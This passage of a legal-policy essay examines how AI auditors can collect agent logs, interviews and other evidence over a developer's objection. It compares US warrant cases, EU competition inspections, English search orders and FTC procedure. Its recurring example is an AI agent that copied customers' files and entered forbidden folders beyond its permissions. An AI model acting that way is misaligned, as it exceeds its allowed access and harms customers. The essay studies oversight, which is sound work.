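Evaluators reply that they can manage this risk, and METR has published its rules for doing so. Only researchers who are evaluating an unreleased model can see its outputs, and they keep the evaluation code in a private copy. Staff refer to the model by an animal codename, even when both people know what it is. New employees practise answering awkward questions in mock conversations. METR also warns them about sensitive names in calendar entries, which appear on meeting-room displays, and about forecasting on public prediction markets where they may have inside knowledge. It logs slips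 and near misses, restricts which devices can reach its systems, and tests its security at least once a year.

These rules come from METR's own description. METR also has a SOC 2 Type I certification, which means an outside accountant examined whether its security controls were suitably designed on a particular date, but not how well they worked over the following months. Codenames protect better against a careless remark than against an employee who leaves for a rival. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move in either direction between AI companies and audit work, which would help with the risk from departing employees.

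The proposed ban on working at two labs at once seems fair if it applies to the individuals who read the labs' secrets. If it applied to whole organisations, METR could not have written its report on four companies, and the few qualified evaluators would each have to choose one client.

METR's policy also shows how confidentiality can conflict with honest reporting. It warns staff that confirming they lack access to something can reveal information, but an auditor has to tell readers about gaps in access. The audit contract should state that disclosing such a gap is not a breach of confidence.

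### Customers' data

Customers have the strongest grounds to object to the auditor reading the logs, because they made no promise to anyone about AI safety. A log of an agent's work for a hospital might contain patients' names, and one from a law firm might contain its clients' secrets. Privacy law, like a contract, can limit the auditor's access. But the customer whose files the agent copied may want the investigation, and could consent to having its sessions read in full.

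For other customers, the narrowest measure is pseudonymisation, which replaces names with consistent codes, as the auditor already proposed in the request. The developer keeps the key that links codes to names.

Pseudonymisation is imperfect, because names also appear in emails and documents that an agent has read. Software that recognises 99% of the names in 10,000 sessions, with 20 names in each, would still miss 2,000 names. Unusual details can also identify a person whose name has been removed, and replacing names with codes isn't enough to make data anonymous under European data protection law. The auditor should therefore read the masked logs on site and keep only what supports a finding.

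The developer's masking software can also hide evidence, for example by removing a folder name that shows the agent had entered a restricted area. To check for this, the auditor could pick a small random sample of entries and have someone with permission to read customer data compare the masked and original versions. If that person works for the developer, the auditor should watch the comparison.

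### Staff privacy and interviews

Staff can reasonably object to an auditor copying a whole chat thread about a model's release, because it may also mention a colleague's illness or a complaint about a manager. They have even more reason to object if the thread appears in a report. The auditor can search by date, project and topic, let someone outside the audit team remove private passages, and identify people by role in the report. A description such as "the engineer on call" is usually enough for a public reader, but the auditor needs to know who that engineer was, or at least have a consistent code for her, to compare her account with the records.

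An interview is riskier for the engineer, who might admit to breaking a rule. She has no constitutional right to a lawyer when talking to a private auditor, because that right protects defendants in criminal prosecutions. The audit clause of the Illinois Act does not give her a lawyer of her own either. The company's lawyer represents the company, which may benefit from blaming her.

A contract can protect employees in audit interviews. It could let an employee bring a lawyer or adviser of her choice, who would have to keep the discussion confidential, and require the auditor to explain at the start who will see the notes. It should also let her decline a question without punishment, though the auditor may record that she did. The company has a legitimate interest in keeping her from repeating its legal advice. Instructing her before the interview not to disclose that advice can address most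 of this concern, so a company lawyer doesn't need to attend.

OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo Research can speak to. Apollo can't publish information based on those conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The confirmation requirement protects OpenAI against an employee's mistaken remark and gives Apollo a reason to look for better evidence. It works badly when an engineer says her manager privately told her to ignore an alarm, because there may be no other evidence and OpenAI has little reason to confirm her account.

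Whistleblower protection may help some staff. The Illinois Act exempts certain safety reports from public-records requests if they come from employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents, a group that might not include the engineer who runs the log storage. A California Assembly committee's analysis of an earlier version of AB 1405 mentions whistleblower protection "in certain cases" and minimum confidentiality standards for auditors. Neither these measures nor the Illinois exemption can replace an interview agreement.

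### Weights, dangerous information and national security

If someone steals a copy of a model's weights, the developer can't get it back or switch it off. This risk justifies a firm refusal to let the weights leave the developer's systems, but not a refusal to allow tests on them. Brundage and colleagues propose running such tests in secure environments, which should also keep the developer from watching or influencing them. Hardware that can prove which software it is running could eventually protect both the developer and the auditor, but trials so far have used only small systems.

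Some evidence is dangerous whoever owns it, such as a transcript containing a working method for making a pathogen or a prompt that defeats a safeguard. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company shares some information with evaluators but not the public partly because malicious actors could use it. The objection is strongest against publishing such evidence and has some force against making unnecessary copies. It is weak against letting a small team with the right expertise read the evidence, since somebody has to judge whether the method works. The audit report can describe how severe the finding is without giving the steps. An objection based on an unfixed flaw should expire once the developer has fixed it, unless other systems have the same flaw.

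National security law is less flexible, because the developer can't waive it. Brundage and colleagues note that export controls may restrict whether foreign nationals can see certain information. Under American rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national can count as an export even inside the United States. A developer that ignored this could commit a crime, so it may have to refuse a particular auditor. The refusal applies only to that person and that item, so the audit firm can assign someone with the required nationality or security clearance, or the developer can apply for a licence. The developer should name the rule it relies on, because the auditor can't check an objection that cites only "national security".

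### Scope and cost

A developer can fairly object to copying five years of messages to answer a question about 90 days. Searching old records takes staff away from other work, and an auditor who can ask for anything may look for faults unrelated to the audit. An objection that a request is out of scope is less convincing when the first evidence shows that the scope was wrong, as happened in the Hugging Face investigation.

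When a developer objects that a request is too burdensome, the usual answer is to narrow it. The auditor might start with one week of logs and ask for more only if those logs show something relevant. The developer should back up its objection with an estimate of the hours and computing involved. A few days of an engineer's time would rarely be a good reason to drop an important request, given what the audit itself costs. A developer that says a request is technically infeasible could demonstrate the problem by trying to export a single day of logs.

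### What survives of the objection to the logs

The objection to the logs looks different when the auditor applies it to each part of an entry:

| Part of the log | Ground for objecting | What the auditor could receive |
|---|---|---|
| Time, tool, permissions and result | Weak | A copy for analysis in a controlled workspace |
| Names of customers and their users | Customer data | Consistent codes; the developer keeps the key |
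| The agent's internal instructions | Trade secret | Full text, for two named auditors on a company machine |
| Contents of customers' files | Customer data, and possibly the customer's own trade secrets | File type, size and location; the contents only if a finding depends on them and the law and the customer allow it |
| Lawyers' comments added after the incident | Privilege | A listing of each comment, with the text removed |

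The developer can still reasonably object to publishing raw logs and to letting a complete copy leave its premises. It can also insist on masking other customers' sessions before the auditor reads them. It has no good ground for withholding the times, tools and permissions, because the auditor needs them to find out whether an agent had entered forbidden folders before. To find out whether a customer had allowed this access, the auditor can send the developer a list of codes and dates and ask for the matching permission records. The developer must keep the original logs during this work, because no one can check the masking or the key to the codes against deleted entries.

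## Can evidence be collected over the developer's objection?

An auditor's power to collect evidence that the developer withholds depends on the source of the auditor's authority. An auditor working under a contract can't take the evidence, but the contract can require the developer to preserve disputed items or let the auditor read them during the dispute. A statute can add penalties for refusing. Only the state can override a refusal immediately, by sending officials who may enter the building and call the police, and a judge often has to approve that first.

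### What contracts and statutes can do

An embedded evaluator with a company laptop might be able to copy the disputed logs in a few minutes, but access to a folder does not by itself give permission to copy its contents. Copying the logs after the developer had objected would probably breach the evaluator's contract and might break laws against unauthorised access to computers.

The contract can deal with this problem before any dispute arises. For example, it could require the developer to stop deletion within 24 hours of a request, even if it objects, and to give a sealed copy to a neutral custodian, who would hold it until someone decides whether the auditor may read it. The developer could still break that promise, and the auditor would then have to sue or report the breach. A stronger contract would have the developer's systems send an encrypted copy of the logs to the custodian every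 night. The developer could still object to anyone opening the copy, but the custodian would already have it. The main drawback is that the developer's customers would have to accept the arrangement.

An auditor who insists on such terms may lose the client to a rival who doesn't. Brundage and colleagues recommend standardised terms of engagement for all auditors, mainly to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. Standard terms would also be a good place for a preservation clause, because no auditor would lose work by asking for it.

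A statute strengthens the auditor's claim to evidence but doesn't necessarily let the auditor collect it over the developer's objection. The Illinois General Assembly gave auditors no power to enter a building or seize a record. An auditor who copied the logs despite a copying ban would be breaking a rule that the Act lets the developer impose.

### Four ways to handle an objection

Collecting over an objection means preserving or copying an item while the objection is undecided, or after someone has overruled it. A contract or law can permit this to different degrees:

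| Design | Preserve | Copy | Read | Rely on | Publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection stops | Only if another rule requires it | No | No | No | Only the fact that the developer objected |
| Preserve without reading | At once | A sealed copy, if the original is at risk | After a ruling | After a ruling | After a ruling, with any redactions |
| Read under reservation | At once | Yes | Yes, by named people | Provisionally | After a ruling, with any redactions |
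| Collection proceeds regardless | At once | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, under the ordinary redaction rules |

Reading under reservation means the developer hands over the item but keeps its objection. If the objection later succeeds, the auditor returns the copy and leaves the item out of the conclusions. This is quick, but people can't forget what they have read. An auditor who has seen logs of the agent entering a forbidden folder five times will know where to look for other evidence, even after formally disregarding those logs. The design is also unsuitable for legal advice, because showing the advice to the auditor may end the privilege despite any reservation.

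When collection proceeds regardless, the developer can complain only afterwards, for instance by asking a court to exclude the evidence.

The parties can apply different designs to different parts of a log. For example, the auditor could read the times and permissions under reservation while the contents of customers' files stay sealed.

### When American inspectors need a warrant

American inspectors usually have to stop when an owner objects and come back with a warrant, because the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government.

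In 1963 a San Francisco housing inspector asked to see rooms where a tenant was living, allegedly in breach of the building's permit. The tenant turned inspectors away three times because they had no warrant, and the city prosecuted him. In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the city could not punish him for refusing. Without a warrant, he had no way to know whether the inspection was necessary, how far the inspector could look, or whether the inspector had any authority. He could challenge the inspection only by refusing and risking a conviction.

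The justices also made these warrants fairly easy to get. For a routine inspection, officials need only reasonable grounds for inspecting the area, even if they have no evidence that a particular building is unsafe. Except in emergencies, they should normally seek a warrant only after someone refuses them entry.

In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same principle to workplace safety. An inspector from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had asked to see the working areas of an electrical and plumbing business in Idaho. Its president, Bill Barlow, asked for a warrant and sent him away. OSHA's regulation already required inspectors who were refused entry to end the inspection, or confine it to places, records and interviews to which nobody objected. They then had to find out the reason for the refusal and report it to their superiors,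 who could go to court.

OSHA's lawyers argued that an employer could hide or correct violations while the inspector was getting a warrant. The majority was unconvinced, because it expected most businesses to consent and because an inspector could get a warrant without telling the owner and return unannounced. The inspector could get a warrant based on a general inspection plan with neutral criteria, and the owner would learn from the warrant what the inspector was looking for. The majority considered clear limits particularly important for searches of documents. Three justices dissented, and one argued that routine safety inspections were reasonable without a warrant.

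Delay would do more damage in the log dispute. Barlow refused entry on 11 September 1975, and a court ordered him to admit the inspector on 30 December, 110 days later. Suppose the auditor asked for the logs on the day of the incident and also waited 110 days for an order. With logs deleted after 120 days, only the last ten of the 90 days before the incident would be left. Barlow received the order six days later and refused again. By then, only four days of logs would have remained. Most warrants take far less time than this constitutional test case did. Still, a rule that stops collection when the developer objects needs a separate duty to preserve the evidence.

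### When American inspectors can go ahead

Officials can sometimes inspect a business in a "closely regulated" industry without a warrant. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *New York v. Burger* (1987), police officers had inspected a Brooklyn junkyard and found stolen vehicles and parts. The majority upheld the search and set three conditions for such inspections:

- The government has a substantial interest in regulating the industry.
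- Inspections without a warrant are necessary for the regulation to work.
- The statute is an adequate substitute for a warrant. It must tell owners that they will face regular inspections for specific purposes, and limit the time, place and scope of those inspections.

New York's law met the second condition because stolen cars can pass through a junkyard quickly, which makes surprise inspections necessary. The owner, Joseph Burger, did not object when the officers announced the inspection, so the case does not show what they could have done if he had refused them entry.

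In *Burger*, the U.S. Supreme Court recalled an older case in which it had disapproved a search of the premises of a caterer who sold alcohol, even though the liquor industry had long been under close supervision. The statute punished owners who refused entry but didn't authorise inspectors to enter without a warrant. By the same reasoning, a law that only penalises an AI developer for denying access wouldn't let officials take logs over the developer's objection. Lawmakers would have to grant that power separately.

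A future AI inspection law would probably satisfy the first *Burger* condition, because states have a substantial interest in preventing catastrophic cyberattacks. The second condition is less certain, because inspectors might not need to act without a warrant if a preservation order could keep the logs safe while they applied for one. Current Illinois law falls well short of the third. From January 2027, Illinois will require large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement and pay a fee to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. That slightly resembles the registration New York requires of junkyards, but it doesn't give developers notice that officials will search them regularly.

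The industry's youth wouldn't necessarily disqualify it. The U.S. Supreme Court has pointed out that if only the length of regulation counted, a dangerous new industry such as nuclear power could never face warrantless inspections. But the exception is contested. The dissenters in *Burger* complained that the majority had found pervasive regulation in "the barest of administrative schemes." New York's highest court later relied on the state's own constitution to reject the exception that the U.S. Supreme Court had applied to the state's junkyards. The U.S. Supreme Court returned to these inspections in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), which is mainly relevant to when an owner can get an objection reviewed.

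### Competition raids in Europe

European competition officials are much less likely to wait when a company objects. Under Regulation 1/2003 (EUR-Lex, 2009, consolidated text), the European Commission can order a company to submit to an inspection. Commission officials may enter the premises, examine and copy business records in any medium, seal rooms and files, and ask staff to explain facts or documents. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 1% of its annual turnover and daily penalties.

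According to the European Commission's *Explanatory note on Commission inspections pursuant to Article 20(4)* (2024), a company may consult an outside lawyer, but inspectors can enter and occupy its offices before the lawyer arrives, and they accept only a short delay before they start examining records. They can require staff to suspend deletion, block user accounts or disconnect computers from the network. The company must preserve evidence from the moment it receives the inspection decision, and this duty continues after the inspectors leave. Deleting evidence can count as obstruction even if the deletion was only negligent.

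If the inspectors run out of time, they can take a copy of the unsearched data to Brussels in a sealed envelope. The Commission invites the company to attend the opening and the rest of the search. Before a selected document enters the case file, the company can claim that it is privileged, contains sensitive personal data or has nothing to do with the investigation. The inspectors have usually examined the document by then, so this step resembles reading under reservation. Using the sealed envelope, officials can also secure a large set of data first and read it later.

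The Commission's inspectors can't use force without help from national authorities, according to *Case C-94/00, Roquette Frères SA v. Directeur général de la concurrence* (Hertogen, 2003). The regulation requires the country concerned to provide that help, with police if necessary. Where national law requires a judge's approval, the judge checks that the Commission's decision to inspect is authentic and that the proposed force is neither arbitrary nor excessive. The judge may ask why the Commission suspects the company, but can't demand the Commission's file or decide that the inspection is unnecessary. Only the EU's Court of Justice can rule on whether the decision was lawful.

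Inspections of private homes need a national judge's approval in every case, under the same EUR-Lex text.

These rules apply only to suspected breaches of competition law, so they don't give the Commission a general right to raid AI developers. A European law modelled on Regulation 1/2003 could let officials copy a developer's logs immediately, but it would need a substitute for the safeguards that come with a formal Commission decision, such as a stated subject and purpose.

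### Private searches under an English court order

English search orders are a closer model for a private auditor, because they let one private party collect evidence from another. A claimant who fears that an opponent will destroy evidence can ask a court for a search order, but the law firm Bates Wells describes the threshold as high.

The order relies on the threat of punishment for the person who has the evidence. The Ministry of Justice's *Model for a search and imaging order* warns at the top that anyone who disobeys may be in contempt of court and may face prison, a fine or the seizure of assets. The warning also covers anyone else who knows about the order and helps someone breach it. In the log dispute, an engineer who knew about such an order and let the deletion run would personally risk these penalties, even if a manager had told her to do it.

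The court also puts other professionals between the two sides. A supervising solicitor explains the order to the respondent, including any rights it gives. Clarke Willmott's *Search and seizure orders* says this role is partly one of "holding the ring", because lawyers often prepare the orders at short notice and can't foresee everything. The respondent has to unlock rooms and devices and supply passwords. A computer specialist then makes complete copies (images) of the devices and online accounts and keeps them under promises to the court.

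A judge quoted in Bates Wells' *Search and imaging orders* thought that once a court grants an imaging order, it should presume that a traditional search is unnecessary unless someone shows otherwise. This supports preserving evidence without reading it, because the claimant has much less reason to search the respondent's offices that day if a specialist holds a complete copy.

A combined model order for searches and imaging came into force on 6 April 2025, but a commentator in the New Law Journal thinks it leaves gaps on privilege, cloud data and enforcement. The first two gaps would matter a great deal to an AI developer, whose logs may include its lawyers' comments and are probably stored on rented servers.

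An auditor needs a legal claim against the developer to apply for a search order, and the developer's refusal to cooperate is not enough by itself. An auditor whose contract gives no right to the logs may not have such a claim. A contract that grants access would strengthen the auditor's position, but a court would still want strong evidence that the developer might destroy the records.

### Surprise inspections for chemical weapons

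Arms-control inspectors deal with governments, whose secrets may be military. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member state can request a "challenge inspection" of a site in another member state that it suspects of breaking the treaty. The inspected state has no right to refuse. The treaty organisation's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if, within 12 hours of receiving the request, three-quarters of all its members (31 of 41) vote to reject it as frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty.

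A short deadline and a high majority mean the inspection goes ahead unless the request is plainly improper. An equivalent rule for AI audits could give a small panel 12 hours to block a request to preserve logs. If the panel did nothing, the developer would have to suspend deletion of the logs.

The inspected state can still protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons through what the treaty calls managed access. It may cover equipment, log off computers, remove sensitive papers or let the inspectors choose a few rooms at random. If it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concern in another way. The two sides can negotiate access for up to 108 hours after the inspectors reach the country, but the state has to secure the site in the meantime, and inspectors can check vehicles leaving it. In the log dispute, suspending deletion would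 likewise keep evidence from disappearing during the negotiation.

No challenge inspection appears to have taken place under the Chemical Weapons Convention since it came into force in 1997. The procedure may still deter cheating, but nobody knows whether its deadlines would hold in a real dispute. Governments may avoid it because a search that found nothing would embarrass the accuser and invite retaliation. A private auditor who depends on the developer for future work might be just as reluctant to use an emergency power.

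### Could a private auditor count as the state?

The Fourth Amendment restrains the government, so it doesn't normally apply to an auditor whom a developer hires. But it can apply to a private party if officials are closely enough involved in what that party does. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the US Supreme Court considered federal rules that allowed, but did not require, private railway companies to test workers for alcohol and drugs in some situations. It held that the Fourth Amendment applied to these tests, partly because the government had removed legal obstacles to testing and wanted access to the results. The Court still upheld the tests, even though the rules did not require warrants.

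An auditor under the Illinois Act looks mostly private. The developer chooses and pays the auditor and can restrict copying, and officials receive a redacted report. But the state requires the audit, gives the auditor a claim to the evidence, and may use the report to enforce the law. A court could decide either way. For now the answer probably makes little practical difference, because the auditor has no power to take anything by force.

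The Fourth Amendment would matter more if a state adopted the California experts' idea of assigning auditors and also let them copy evidence over objection. A developer could then argue that each copy was a government search, which would require a warrant, valid consent or a statute that met the *Burger* conditions. Lawmakers might say that a company consents to inspection by choosing to build frontier models, and the U.S. Supreme Court has used similar reasoning about gun dealers who accept a federal licence. But in *Barlow's*, the Court refused to treat merely doing business across state lines as consent to a search.

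The question is harder for embedded evaluators. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that employees may report violations they see at work and that the government may use those reports, but it did not accept that a government inspector could therefore enter areas open only to employees. An evaluator whom the developer has invited in, and who notices a violation during ordinary work, resembles the employee. The evaluator would be much more like an inspector if an official had asked them to search for the violation.

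The US Constitution also limits the delegation of public power to private parties. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let some coal producers and miners set wages and hours for others. A law that let a private auditor overrule a developer's objection to handing over a document, with penalties if the developer disobeyed, would delegate a much smaller power but invite the same challenge, especially if the auditor competed with other firms that had an interest in the result. The risk would be smaller if the auditor collected the evidence and an official or court made any binding decision about it.

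European competition law lets outsiders take a limited part in official inspections. Regulation 1/2003 gives the same powers to Commission officials and to "other accompanying persons authorised by the Commission". The outsider's authority comes from a written document that states the inspection's subject and purpose. A public authority that wanted AI specialists to help copy a developer's logs could use similar terms.

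### The case for going ahead

The best reason to collect evidence despite an objection is that the evidence may be gone by the time the objection is resolved. Logs expire, and developers replace or withdraw models. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI had already deactivated the research model behind most of the agents, so the investigators couldn't query it even though the company was cooperating.

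Delay also helps a developer whose logs show earlier thefts more than one whose logs are harmless, because each day of deletion can remove more of the evidence. If an objection automatically stops collection, a developer with something to hide has reason to object even on weak grounds.

The U.S. Supreme Court could tolerate some delay in *Barlow's* partly because it had seen no widespread pattern of refusals. Delay also risked less there than it does in an AI audit, because an employer who repairs a dangerous machine before the inspector returns avoids a penalty but still makes workers safer. When a developer lets its logs expire, auditors lose evidence with no gain in safety.

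### The case against

Once an auditor has seen a trade secret or a patient's medical records, no later ruling can undo the disclosure. An innocent developer has as much to lose from that disclosure as a guilty one.

The power to continue over objections also tempts auditors to search for anything at all. American colonists resented general warrants, which let officials search without evidence of a particular offence, and the U.S. Supreme Court relied on that history in *Barlow's*. Ninety days of agent logs could contain thousands of sessions that have nothing to do with the theft. An auditor who read them all might find a serious but unrelated safety problem, which the public would probably want to know about. But a developer that had agreed to a narrow audit would then have reason to negotiate harder next time.

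The most serious drawback of compulsion for today's auditors is probably the loss of cooperation. OpenAI gave the Hugging Face investigators more transcripts after they explained what was missing, whereas a company under compulsion might have supplied only what the original request described. Engineers who see auditors as opponents may also stop volunteering which log or colleague could answer a question.

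This argument is much stronger against reading disputed evidence than against preserving it. A developer may reasonably be angry if an auditor reads its secrets before anyone has considered its objection, but it has less reason to be angry about a temporary halt to deletion, especially if it agreed to that rule in the contract.

### Where preserving without reading works

Preserving the logs unread therefore addresses most of the concerns on both sides. It also lets the auditor ask the developer to preserve more logs than the auditor later asks to read. For example, the developer could keep the sessions of every agent variant, and the auditor could later ask to read only those in which an agent copied files.

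This breadth is useful because an auditor often doesn't know at first which records matter. If OpenAI had preserved only the records its first search found in the Hugging Face investigation, those needed for its later, better search might have been lost.

Preserving records can still break promises to delete customers' data on time, and it increases the amount of data that could be stolen. The hold should therefore cover a defined set of records and end on a fixed date unless the auditor asks for a ruling. If a law requires deletion, the developer should identify the records affected and ask whether it can lawfully keep a masked version.

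The auditor also has to be able to trust that the sealed records haven't been changed. If the developer keeps the only copy, it could change the logs before the ruling, so a neutral custodian is safer for records the developer has a motive to alter.

### Where it fails

If a model test hasn't been run yet, the developer has no result to seal, but it can preserve what is needed to run the test later, such as the model's weights, internal instructions, tool settings and filters. That may be enough for a simple test. In the log dispute, though, the agent acted inside a customer's network, where passwords, files and software change every day. The same model might behave differently in a reconstruction of that network six weeks later, and the auditor wouldn't know whether the model or the reconstruction was responsible.

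If the developer objects to a test that depends on present conditions, the parties need either a quick decision or a way to run the test without waiving the objection. A neutral specialist could run it on the developer's machines and seal the outputs before the auditor sees them. Sealing protects the secrets in the results, but it doesn't help if the developer objects that the test itself is dangerous. An auditor should not run a live cyberattack over a reasonable safety objection merely because the opportunity will pass.

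Interviews are also difficult because a witness's memory fades, and during a long dispute she may hear colleagues' accounts, leave the company or receive advice about what to say. The engineer on call could write down what she remembers the same day and give the sealed statement to a neutral person. A neutral interviewer could also record her answers and keep the recording sealed until a ruling. Either method is better than waiting, but the auditor loses the chance to ask follow-up questions while the engineer's memory is fresh. Neither method justifies forcing her to speak.

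Despite its strong powers, the European Commission needs a person's consent for a general interview, according to the EUR-Lex text. During an inspection, however, its officials can ask staff to explain facts and documents related to the subject of the inspection. If an employee without authority to speak for the company answers, the Commission gives the company a period to correct or add to the explanation. An audit contract could make a similar distinction by having the engineer agree in advance to explain how to read a log entry, even during a dispute, while allowing the engineer to decline broader questions until someone has ruled on the objection.

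Preservation also does nothing to stop ongoing harm. If the agent may still be copying customers' files, no one can use a sealed log to find out which networks are at risk. The US Supreme Court's rule in *Camara* allowed for emergencies, and a contract could do the same by letting two named auditors immediately read the times, tools and permissions in the current day's logs. Older logs could stay sealed until someone rules on the developer's objection.

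## When are objections heard, and who decides them?

Sealing the disputed logs only postpones the argument over whether they can be read. Someone still has to hear the developer's objection, and the timing of that hearing determines which harms it can prevent.

| When the hearing takes place | What it can prevent | What it can't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone preserves or copies the item | Overbroad collection; theft of a copy that nobody needed | Deletion or alteration while the parties argue |
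| After preservation, before the auditor reads the item | Disclosure of secrets to the auditor | Late deletion of customers' data; delay to the audit |
| After reading, before the auditor relies on the item or publishes it | Mistaken conclusions; disclosure to the public | Disclosure to the auditor, who can't forget the item |

### A hearing before anyone has to comply

Los Angeles used to require hotels to keep guest records for 90 days and show them to any police officer who asked. An operator who refused risked six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. In the US Supreme Court's *City of Los Angeles, California v. Patel et al* (2015), five of the nine justices struck down the duty to show the records on demand, because operators could not have a neutral person review the demand before they faced a penalty. The majority worried that police could harass a hotel with repeated checks. Even if officers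 had searched a hotel ten times a day for three months and found nothing, its operator would still risk arrest by refusing the next search.

The right to a review is fairly modest. Officers can demand the records with an administrative subpoena, usually a simple form, without showing probable cause to suspect a violation. A hearing takes place only if the operator objects, and a neutral decision-maker, such as an administrative law judge (who hears disputes within a government agency), then decides whether the operator must comply. The majority cited a 2002 Justice Department report that counted about 335 federal powers to issue such subpoenas, so the procedure is familiar.

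The city argued that operators could falsify their records while they waited for a hearing. The majority answered, as the Court had in *Barlow's*, that officials could get a surprise warrant. It added that an officer who reasonably suspected tampering could guard the records until the hearing, which "ought not take long". *Patel* therefore lets officials secure evidence before the hearing but not read it. Stanford Law School's *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) describes the justices' sharp disagreement about this. Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, objected to police standing guard at the reception desk and thought the procedure unworkable in a city with about 2,000 hotels.

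His objection is weaker for agent logs, because an engineer can switch off deletion without anyone having to guard them. But a developer that lets routine deletion continue may not be tampering, so an AI rule based on *Patel* should require preservation whatever the developer's motives. The decision does not rule that out, since it did not question the city's separate rule that hotels must keep their records for 90 days. A state could likewise make developers keep agent logs for a fixed period without offering a hearing each time.

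Like other Fourth Amendment rulings, *Patel* gives a developer no rights against an auditor it has hired, and the usual exceptions for consent, warrants and emergencies apply. The exception for closely regulated industries might also apply, but the majority noted that the Court had recognized only four such industries in 45 years, and a court would have to add frontier AI as a fifth.

### Why the deletion date matters

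Suppose the developer in the log dispute deleted its logs after 30 days instead of 120. The auditor requests them ten days after the incident, the developer objects, and a ruling takes 28 days. The auditor wins on day 38, but the log of the incident expired on day 30, and the earlier logs expired before that. With the original 120-day limit, the auditor would lose only about the first eight of the 90 days of logs to the same delay.

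A faster ruling would save some but not most of the logs, because those for 70 of the 90 days had already been deleted under the 30-day limit when the auditor made the request. A contract should therefore require the developer to stop deleting logs as soon as it learns of a serious incident, without waiting for the auditor to ask.

### The sealed envelope

In European competition cases, officials can take a copy of a disputed document but can't read it until they have dealt with the company's claim that it is privileged. The leading case, an earlier round of *Akzo*, began in February 2003, when European Commission inspectors searched offices in Manchester and disagreed with the company about whether five documents were privileged. The inspectors weren't sure about two of them, both copies of the same memo, so they took copies away in a sealed envelope. The lead inspector was certain that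 the other three, some handwritten notes and two emails, were not privileged, and added copies to the case file unsealed.

The company challenged this before the EU's Court of First Instance, whose judgment appears in Trans-Lex's *Akzo Nobel Chemicals Ltd and Akcros Chemicals Ltd v. Commission*. The court held that putting a disputed document in the file unsealed amounts to rejecting the privilege claim, because officials can then read it immediately. The company must be able to challenge that decision separately. If it had to wait until the Commission found a breach of competition law, winning in court would come too late to undo the disclosure, and the Commission might never make such a finding.

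The Commission had argued that any harm was easy to remedy because it couldn't use a privileged document as evidence. But the Association of Corporate Counsel, an in-house lawyers' group whose European chapter supported the company in court, says officials are not allowed to read a document and then promise not to rely on it.

A company that claims a document is privileged must give European Commission officials supporting details, such as who wrote it, for whom and why, but need not disclose its contents. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *CFI Rejects Legal Privilege for In House Lawyers* (2007) explains that the company can refuse to let officials take even a "cursory look" if that would reveal what the document says. If the details don't convince the officials, they can seal a copy, but they can't read it until the Commission has issued a decision that the company can challenge in court. The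 company then has two months to bring that challenge. According to WilmerHale's *EU Court Clarifies Limits on Legal Privilege in European Commission Investigations*, it must also ask the court within those two months to protect the document while the case continues.

This procedure keeps evidence from being destroyed or read too early, but it can take years. The court ruled in September 2007, more than four and a half years after the inspection. In that time, an AI developer would probably have replaced the model the auditor was asking about.

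The parties also disagreed about who should keep the envelope. A European lawyers' association wanted the court's registry or a neutral third party to hold it. If the Commission did keep such documents, the association said, they should at least go to a hearing officer, out of the competition department's reach. The same concern applies to an AI audit, because the auditor has the strongest interest in opening the envelope.

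The court's rule covers only legal privilege. An audit contract could extend the rule to a secret training method or a customer's files, but would need much shorter deadlines.

### Petitions to the Federal Trade Commission

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has deadlines for objecting to its demands for evidence and for ruling on those objections. It can send a company a civil investigative demand, a written order to produce documents, answer questions or testify. A company that objects can petition the FTC to narrow or cancel ("quash") the demand. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Inquiries; Investigations; Compulsory Processes* (2023), the company must first discuss its objections with FTC staff, normally within 14 days of receiving the demand. It has 20 days to file the petition, or less if the documents are due sooner. The FTC then has 40 days to rule.

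The early meeting is worth copying. If the company's electronic records are in dispute, it has to bring someone who understands them. Except in extraordinary circumstances, the FTC will consider only objections raised at this stage. In the log dispute, the engineer who runs the log storage might explain that a masked export would take two days, which could settle an objection about cost before anyone had to rule on it.

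A petition pauses only the disputed part of the demand. The US Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 57b–1* requires the company to comply with the rest. Under a similar rule, a developer that objected only to revealing the contents of customers' files would still have to produce the times, tools and permissions on schedule.

Under the FTC's procedure, a ruling takes 60 days if both sides use all their time. A request made on day 10 of the log dispute would get a ruling on day 70, when 40 of the 90 days of logs would have expired under the 120-day limit. The procedure therefore depends on companies preserving the material until the ruling. FTC rules release a company from that duty if it hears nothing in writing from FTC staff for twelve months. An AI audit should have a much shorter limit, or customers' data could remain in storage for a year after it was no longer needed.

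The FTC rules on these petitions against its own demands, so it isn't a neutral judge. Its staff can reply to a petition without showing the company the reply. The company's main protection is that the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand. For some antitrust demands, the US Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* lets the company take its petition directly to a federal district court, also within 20 days.

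FTC petitions and rulings become public, apart from confidential details. This helps other companies predict which objections will succeed, and may discourage weak ones. AI auditors could publish anonymised rulings for the same reasons, though there are so few frontier developers that readers might easily guess which company was involved.

### What the AI Act adds

Article 94 of the AI Act, quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, gives providers of general-purpose models the procedural rights in Article 18 of Regulation 2019/1020, the EU law on checking whether products comply with EU rules. Article 18 gives a company at least ten working days to be heard before an authority takes a measure against it. In urgent cases, the authority can act first and hear the company afterwards.

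A developer that received notice on day 10 would have at least ten working days, or about two weeks, to respond. If the response were due around day 24, a quick decision could still save the incident log under the 30-day limit. But the response period could be longer, and the authority also needs time to decide.

It is also unclear whether a request for logs is a measure that requires a hearing. EU lawmakers wrote Article 18 for product regulators, and Article 94 applies it to AI models with the necessary changes ("mutatis mutandis"). Even if Article 18 covers the request, the Commission would hear objections to its own demand, and neither article provides for a sealed copy of the logs.

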